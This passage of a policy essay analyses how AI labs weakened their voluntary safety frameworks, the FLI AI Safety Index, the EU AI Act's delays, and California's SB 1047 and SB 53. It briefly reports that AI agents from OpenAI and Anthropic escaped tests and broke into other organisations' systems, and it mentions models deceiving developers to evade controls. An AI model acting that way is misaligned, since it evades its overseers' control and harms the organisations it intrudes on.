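Some rows show changes that are not plain retreats. Anthropic said that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often instead of well. OpenAI's old scale measured the risk that remained after safeguards. The new one measures a model's abilities, and OpenAI then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, so "high" doesn't mean quite the same thing on both scales. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but also found that OpenAI had not said how certain it must be that a safeguard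 works. It concluded that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

The timing of Anthropic's change on insiders looks worse. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied the level 3 safeguards to a model. The company argued that the danger at level 3 came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by one of a few employees would not much affect this danger. That may be correct, but a promise narrowed just before it first applies is weak evidence that a company will let its framework constrain it.

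The promise to pause matters most. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The version in force since July 2026 requires Anthropic to delay a model in only two situations, and only if the model can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level is containing the risk, it must match them. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop in the situation that most people expect, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider stopping.

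Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, said in a podcast that RSPs were never meant as a promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, in which Anthropic committed to pause, made an exception only for extreme emergencies, and ruled out its competitors' behaviour as an excuse. Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government. A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that the competitor rule had changed by the policy's second version, in which Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to create the same danger anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

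Fortune reported that OpenAI had added a clause in 2025 under which it would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. This is nearly the same as the white knight clause Campos described, and by 2026 both companies with the best-known frameworks had a version of it.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed promises to pause. The institute, a nonprofit, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to the largest training runs, so it cares more than most about such promises.

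### Why the companies changed their minds

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused alone while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It conceded that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed a similar concern.

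Anthropic also found that its thresholds did not work as well as it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but the tests did not show that they were clearly dangerous. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished. The uncertain results were enough for Anthropic to add its own safeguards, but they were weak evidence for persuading governments or competitors.

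Anthropic might also later need some safeguards that no single company could put in place. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said it rewrote the policy instead because easy definitions would have defeated the policy's purpose.

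OpenAI gave a narrower reason for dropping persuasion, saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, which covers only thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised that the revision as a whole would bring a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for reducing them.

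These explanations support part of each side's case from 2023. Campos had doubted that companies would make their frameworks more ambitious over time, and they later weakened their commitments to pause. But the frameworks did affect how companies acted. Anthropic says its policy led it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that some other companies then built similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, notes that the rewrite did not lower any safeguard already in place. The rewrite also added regular public reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, with outside review in some cases.

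OpenAI's framework faced a test in August 2026. Its 2025 text requires the company to halt further development of a model with critical abilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other uses of Astra had to wait for better security, but some training and testing continued under the new controls.

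This was an expensive slowdown, though not a complete halt. The framework was only part of the cause, because OpenAI also cited a recent incident in which its agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI said it would revise the framework, as Anthropic had done with its own when it neared the higher thresholds.

Anthropic's retreat also led it to ask for more regulation. Its 2026 policy recommends that third parties decide whether each frontier developer has made an adequate case for safety, and in June it proposed mandatory testing. Hubinger had expected governments to act because voluntary promises were working, but Anthropic was now asking them to act partly because a voluntary promise had not held. One reader who returned to Hubinger's post wrote that voluntary RSPs were not pauses done right, but that RSPs imposed by international regulation might be.

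### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute regularly grades AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The grades follow the American university scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0 and an F zero.

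| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

A small change in score can change a company's grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large for small changes to explain.

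Mistral, xAI and Z.ai all signed the Seoul commitments, but two years later none of them got better than a D for its framework in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index also contrasts Europe's lead in regulation with Mistral's last place. This is embarrassing for Europe, but it is a weak test of Europe's rules, which also apply to the top-ranked American companies when they sell their models there.

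The index measures what a company plans, tests and discloses, so a candid company may score higher than a secretive one with the same practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. Even for the three leading companies, their lowest scores were in existential safety, the area closest to the frameworks' purpose.

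### Whether a legal duty rewards vague plans

Dickens worries that a company bound by law to its own plan will promise very little. Expected fines would give it a reason to do so. If the fine for breaking a promise is *F* and the chance of having to pay it is *q*, the promise costs the company *qF* on average. A promise to run a particular test every three months has a noticeable *q*, while a promise to take appropriate measures has a *q* close to zero because nobody could prove a breach.

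Anthropic's record shows how this can happen even without a fine. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, which counted as a lapse only because it had promised a definite interval, and it responded by doubling the interval. It also concluded that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies. The delay was harmless and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it, but a company facing fines would have a stronger reason to avoid promising a specific number at all.

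The evidence that the law caused the vagueness is weaker. Anthropic's first big revision and OpenAI's both came before California passed SB 53. Anthropic dropped the pause promise less than two months after that law took effect, but did not cite legal liability as a reason. A company might not disclose such a reason, but the reasons Anthropic did give are enough to explain the change.

Companies have also limited their legal duties by keeping voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in compliance documents and keeps its scaling policy as a voluntary plan. OpenAI (2026) did much the same that May, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules and left practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. This separation removes some of the pressure to write a vague voluntary plan,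 since a company can make ambitious commitments without adding to its legal duties. It also leaves the promises people argued about in 2023 mostly outside the law, so a company can weaken them without changing the document that a regulator reads.

A law can prevent some of this by deciding what a plan must cover. The European code requires every signatory to assess four dangers, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework, but a year later the contents page of its *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Persuasion and harmful manipulation are not identical categories, and OpenAI still sets the tiers of risk itself, but it had to return to a subject it had chosen to leave out. Anthropic's proposal for third-party judges would go further, because the judges could reject a company's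 case for safety if its plan was vague.

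## The European Union's AI Act and its delays

The European Union (EU) began with a broad, binding law, whereas the US and UK governments began with pledges. The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Less than two years later, EU legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, the largest part of the law, just before most of them were due to apply. They kept the rules for the most powerful models on schedule, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order such a model off the European market.

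### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. It allows high-risk uses under conditions. These include uses that can seriously affect a person's life, such as hiring, marking exams or deciding asylum claims, and AI that serves as a safety part in a product such as a lift or a toy. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets these requirements before selling it. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and a year later for AI in products.

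The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to document how the models work and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The Commission could not enforce any of these rules for the first year.

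Companies still do most of the assessing themselves, so the Act's rules for frontier models work much like modest ones day to day. But the regulator's power to withdraw a model is a stronger control, at least in theory.

### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it in a process with nearly 1,000 participants (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began.

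A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promised that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they followed the code. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and the list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

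The safety chapter requires a safety framework, a report to the Commission's AI Office on each model, and outside evaluation of new models unless they are similar to ones already shown to be safe. The outside evaluation requirement is stronger than ordinary disclosure. It stayed in the final code even though Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology industry association, complained during drafting that legislators had explicitly rejected mandatory external assessments when they negotiated the Act.

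Other parts of the code became weaker. The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second split the list into systemic risks and "additional risks for consideration", and the third made the second group more clearly optional. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objected that privacy had become an optional risk and that environmental harm had disappeared. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks that a company had chosen to identify. The third draft also left out numerical performance indicators, as the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated.

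The final text dropped the two-level list, a change Torchio and Goodger welcomed. It also dropped whistleblower protections and a procedure for assessing whether a company's measures were adequate. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Torchio and Goodger report that industry had privileged access to the Commission and that the Trump administration tried to influence the text, but they still judged the result an acceptable compromise.

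They identified a weakness that soon mattered a great deal. A company does not have to give regulators its full report on a model until it releases the model. Regulators might therefore learn of a dangerous capability too late, and the code did little about models that a company was still testing or using internally.

### From "no pause" to a postponement

Calls for a pause grew while the experts were finishing the code. In May 2025 a news report said the Commission was considering a pause. Torchio and Goodger write that the Commission had contemplated one only in case the technical standards ran into trouble. In early July, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian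 prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, called for a delay to the high-risk rules.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start once technical standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for the sensitive uses, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The deal replaced the Commission's condition with fixed dates. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The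 amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

The dates below come mainly from the adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rule | Earlier date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
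| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National test environments for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
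| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Some of the changes are permanent. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now companies only have to take measures to support that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. They also moved industrial machinery out of the Act's direct scope and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

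The delay also has a lasting effect, because it lets more systems qualify for an exemption in the original Act. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before they started to apply, unless its maker significantly changes the design. For example, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the rules. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Software changes often, so many systems may not keep the exemption for long.

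### Simplification or rollback

The official reason for the delay is that Europe was not ready. The Act left the technical details of the high-risk rules to standards written by two private bodies, and these were late. National regulators were late too. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact point, though the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Without standards, a company would have had to guess what the law required, and in many countries it might not have known which office to ask. According to the regulation, starting on time would have raised costs too much to be justified.

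Supporters also saw the delay as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council, places it among ten packages that the Commission had proposed since February 2025 to simplify laws in areas including farming and chemicals. It also presents the new ban on sexual deepfakes as proof that the EU was still protecting people's rights. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, in *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026), found that the relief beyond the delay was more limited than expected.

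In November 2025 more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions attacked the Commission's digital proposals, which included the delay and changes to data protection law, as a historic retreat on digital rights. People applying for jobs or asylum will wait 16 months longer for protections that legislators had promised them. If late standards justify delaying the law, the companies that help write those standards have an incentive to finish them late.

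The official reasons explain the new dates fairly well, and fixing the dates partly addresses the worry about incentives, because the rules now start whether or not the standards are ready. But late standards don't explain why legislators loosened the training duty, which was already in force and didn't depend on the standards. The regulation justifies that change by citing the burden on smaller companies, which is a reason to require less of those companies. So "rollback" is a fair description of some of the Omnibus, though not of its treatment of frontier models.

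The Omnibus strengthened the regulator in a few places. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office can enter business premises, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. But the Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a binding legal act, which was one way to give the voluntary code more force.

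### The AI Office's first months with its new powers

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the powers the Commission has had over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers where discussions are not enough.

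By early December 2026 the AI Office had used only the mildest of its powers, the request for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies under the Act. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman who was asked about OpenAI's agents said the developers should "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to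 a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, the AI Office asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone or restricted a model.

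An investigation could fail because the Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption covers internal testing, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can recall a model on sale but can do little about a more dangerous one in a company's test environment. Torchio and Goodger had found a similar gap in the code a year earlier.

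The office is also small. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Four months in, the office has moved faster than a regulator that only talks, and faster than Britain's institute legally could, but so far it has only made companies answer questions.

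### What the Act did to the demand for stronger rules

The new ban on sexual deepfakes is the best European evidence for the ratchet effect. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real women and children. By July legislators had added a ban to the Act. The scandal caused the change, but the Act already had definitions, penalties and a list of prohibited practices, and an amending bill was already before Parliament. Without these, legislators would probably have needed much longer. However, the same bill postponed the high-risk rules, which counts slightly against the ratchet claim.

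The Act has changed what European officials can say in public about frontier models. A spokesman can refer to an existing power to recall an American company's model, while British ministers still reject mandatory testing before release. Campaigners now argue about how to use the law. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. It also called for the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their own models, and for EU support for an international AI body that Canada had proposed.

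The letter could also be a sign that the Act has reduced demand for stronger rules, since none of those requests is for licensing or a halt to development. But there is little reason to think that Europe would have passed a licensing law without the Act. Its governments were already worried about falling behind the United States and China, and had only just agreed to the Act's lighter duties.

The Act has had less influence abroad than its supporters hoped. South Korea passed a law with a similar risk-based design in December 2024, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The Trump administration treated Europe's digital rules as an attack on American companies. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement in November 2026, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but had not yet persuaded Trump.

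The pattern of delays suggests that the Act's breadth hurt it. The high-risk rules covered banks, hospitals, employers and toy makers, which gave companies in almost every industry a reason to complain. They also needed dozens of standards and working regulators in 27 countries. The frontier rules bound a handful of mostly American companies and needed one office in Brussels. The executives who wrote in July 2025 wanted a pause on both sets of rules but got one only for the high-risk rules. A narrower law would probably have given fewer people a reason to oppose it.

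Breadth was only part of the cause. In April 2025, the EU had already postponed some of its corporate sustainability rules, which have nothing to do with AI. Timing also mattered. The postponed AI rules had not started to apply, so few people relied on them and many companies had not yet paid to comply. Most of the rules already in force survived. Hubinger had expected companies to accept strict conditions more easily if the conditions lay in the future, but the Act shows that this approach also gives companies years to get them postponed.

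The research exemption will be a better test of the ratchet claim than the Omnibus was. Legislators finished the Omnibus before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape in July 2026, so they could not respond to it. If a court or the Commission's lawyers decide that the Act does not cover such tests, legislators will have to amend the Act again to close the gap, and the companies that won a delay in 2026 will have another chance to ask for changes of their own.

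## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the weaker SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, steered SB 1047 through the California legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a much weaker bill by Wiener. In rejecting SB 1047, Newsom warned that it could falsely reassure the public, an objection usually made to weak rules.

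### The two bills, duty by duty

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Most of these details come from *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that compares the two bills.

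SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety framework they publish. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. But the law sets no standard for how the company handles these subjects, so a company that used no outside assessors could apparently meet that requirement by saying so.

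| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | All developers of covered models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | In place before training, with reasonable measures against critical harm | Published and followed, with content the company chooses |
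| Shutdown | Ability to shut the model down completely | No duty |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Published summary of the risks at release |
| Audits | Outside auditor | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees only, with extra protection for those in safety roles |
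| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Who can update the thresholds | A new Board of Frontier Models | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
| Providers of large computing clusters | Check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duty |

The maximum penalties for an expensive model would have been much higher under SB 1047 than they are under SB 53. If a company had spent $1 billion on computing to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation whatever the model cost, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to have the full duties. However, the larger SB 1047 penalties applied when a model had caused harm or posed an imminent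 risk to public safety, while SB 53's penalty also covers a missing report or a company's failure to follow its own framework.

SB 1047 would also have let the state's attorney general sue for damages and ask a court to order a company to stop, while SB 53 allows only the civil penalty. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published while SB 53 was still before the legislature, the frameworks could help people who sue AI companies under other laws, because they create a public record of what the industry considers reasonable care.

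The incident-reporting rules are narrower than they first appear. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if somebody dies or is injured. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Because of these limits, the law did not cover a real AI break-in that happened later.

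SB 1047 was a stronger control than SB 53 because it could have stopped a release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, described it as mostly a duty to have a safety policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. That fairly describes what most developers would have done under the bill most of the time. SB 53 keeps much of that duty but gives the state no way to reject the policy.

### Newsom's argument about false security

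In his veto message to the state senate, Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so would have imposed strict rules on large models even for trivial tasks but none on small models making important decisions. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and did not hold back innovation.

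In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said that Newsom, in his veto message, faulted SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the bill. He added that the veto left AI companies facing no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

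Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom really objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models, since Newsom had warned only weeks earlier about SB 1047's "chilling effect". He thought the real reasons were some mixture of worry about the industry, lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. He also quoted Michael Cohen, who pointed out that the state could start with the biggest models and extend the law later. This is the ratchet argument, which the veto message does not address.

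Newsom's motives are hard to establish, but his argument's premise about small models was reasonable. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon showed that a fairly small developer could build a very capable model, and the experts Newsom appointed after the veto cited it as a warning against rules based on a company's size. A threshold based on computation can also miss many developers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the AI law research group LawAI, found that in late January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed 10²⁶ operations, and only OpenAI of the two met SB 53's revenue test.

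A gap in coverage is normally a reason to extend a law, though, and SB 1047 had a way to do that. If small models became dangerous, its Board of Frontier Models could have updated the range of models covered without waiting for another bill. The veto blocked this board, which was the only body in the bill that could have fixed the problem Newsom described.

A strong law may reassure people more than a weak one. A voter who hears that California bans unreasonably dangerous models may worry less than one who hears that companies must publish documents about them. But reassurance is false only to the extent that people feel safer than they are. SB 1047 might have reassured people more than a weaker law and also made them safer, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would have raised public confidence more than public safety.

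SB 53 makes Newsom's argument against SB 1047 harder to defend. It keeps SB 1047's computation threshold, adds a revenue threshold for the main duties, and creates no board. If covering only the largest models creates false security, SB 53 should create it too. Yet *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, said the law would help build public trust. Newsom could reply that a disclosure law promises less, and that by 2025 he had the expert evidence he had asked for. Those are decent reasons to prefer SB 53, but they don't explain why leaving out smaller models would create false security under SB 1047 and not under SB 53.

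The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made a similar argument against SB 53, complaining that the bill failed to address "small but malicious models". In the same letter, which the Assembly committee quotes, they called the $1 million penalty excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized. The complaint about coverage may have been sincere, but the groups were not asking for a tougher law overall.

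### The measures Newsom cited instead

The veto message gives some support to the complacency claim in its usual form. When Newsom rejected SB 1047, he listed work already under way: guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, risk studies he had ordered from state agencies in 2023, and more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed in the previous month. On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office (2024) announced another bill, SB 896, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to expand its study of how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure.

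Newsom cited existing, weaker measures when he vetoed the stronger bill. That matters because, unlike a lobbyist who would oppose any rule, he might have signed it. He also said that California had to adopt safety protocols and might need to act without Congress, and he did not claim that the existing measures made a law unnecessary. Those measures probably made the veto easier to defend, but there is little sign that they caused it. By the San Francisco Public Press's count, 165 industry-side opponents had lobbied against the bill.

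Newsom also promised to develop new rules with outside experts. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Mowshowitz took Li's involvement as a sign that Newsom would regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. He thought this would burden ordinary businesses without preventing a catastrophe, because a sufficiently capable model is dangerous whatever its developer says it is for.

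The group's report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended more disclosure about the most capable models, a system for reporting incidents, independent evaluation, and whistleblower protections that covered contractors. It compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused cancer and hidden it. The report did not endorse a bill, and Transformer noted that it avoided any serious discussion of legal liability, but its advice otherwise resembled much of what Newsom had vetoed.

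The governor's study group gave Senator Scott Wiener a basis for expanding SB 53, although Hartzog and colleagues warned that such groups can be a way to delay a law. SB 53 had started as a smaller bill to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster for researchers. On 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Wiener's office, announced amendments based on the group's report. The governor would find it awkward to veto a bill that followed advice he had commissioned.

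### What the legislature cut from SB 53

The stronger version of SB 53 lasted less than two months. The Assembly's appropriations committee weakened it on 29 August 2025, and by 5 September further amendments had made dozens of deletions and additions, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly's privacy committee then listed the changes legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns, the most important of which are in the table.

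| Provision | Before the cuts | In the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Definition of a covered developer | Attorney general could update it | Only the legislature can update it |
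| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Some types of critical safety incident | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only if harm results |
| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and made in good faith |

Removing the audits did the most damage. The working group had summed up its approach as "trust, but verify", and the audits were the main way to verify that a company was following its framework. Without them, as Transformer pointed out, the state would depend on whistleblowers and whatever incident reports it received. Further amendments in early September reduced the number of people who could safely blow the whistle, so each cut made the other worse.

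The audits would not have started for more than four years, so they seem a good test of Hubinger's expectation that companies would accept strict conditions more readily if those conditions lay in the future. Opponents still did not accept them. They may have expected the audits to be hard to remove once the law had passed, as the ratchet claim predicts.

The higher revenue threshold probably changed less. Google, Meta and OpenAI had revenues far above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would fall below either figure, a weakness the working group had pointed out in thresholds based on company size. Such a start-up still has to report critical incidents if it trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, but it does not have to publish a safety framework.

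It is not clear who asked for each cut. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. A year earlier, David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who had advised California legislators, told a US Senate hearing that industry lobbyists often turned up late in the process asking to replace "shall" with "may".

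This modest law also directly blocks stronger local rules, though few cities were likely to adopt any. It overrides any rule on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk that a California city or county adopted after the start of 2025. San Francisco, where several of the companies have their headquarters, therefore cannot require the audits that the state dropped.

### How companies, advocates and the press received it

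Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, contrasting the bill's disclosure duties with the technical mandates that it said had "plagued" SB 1047. It acknowledged that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did, but argued that without it, companies in a close race would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law has not prevented all such cuts, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause five months after Newsom signed the bill. But companies can no longer stop publishing frameworks altogether, which is closer to the benefit Anthropic described.

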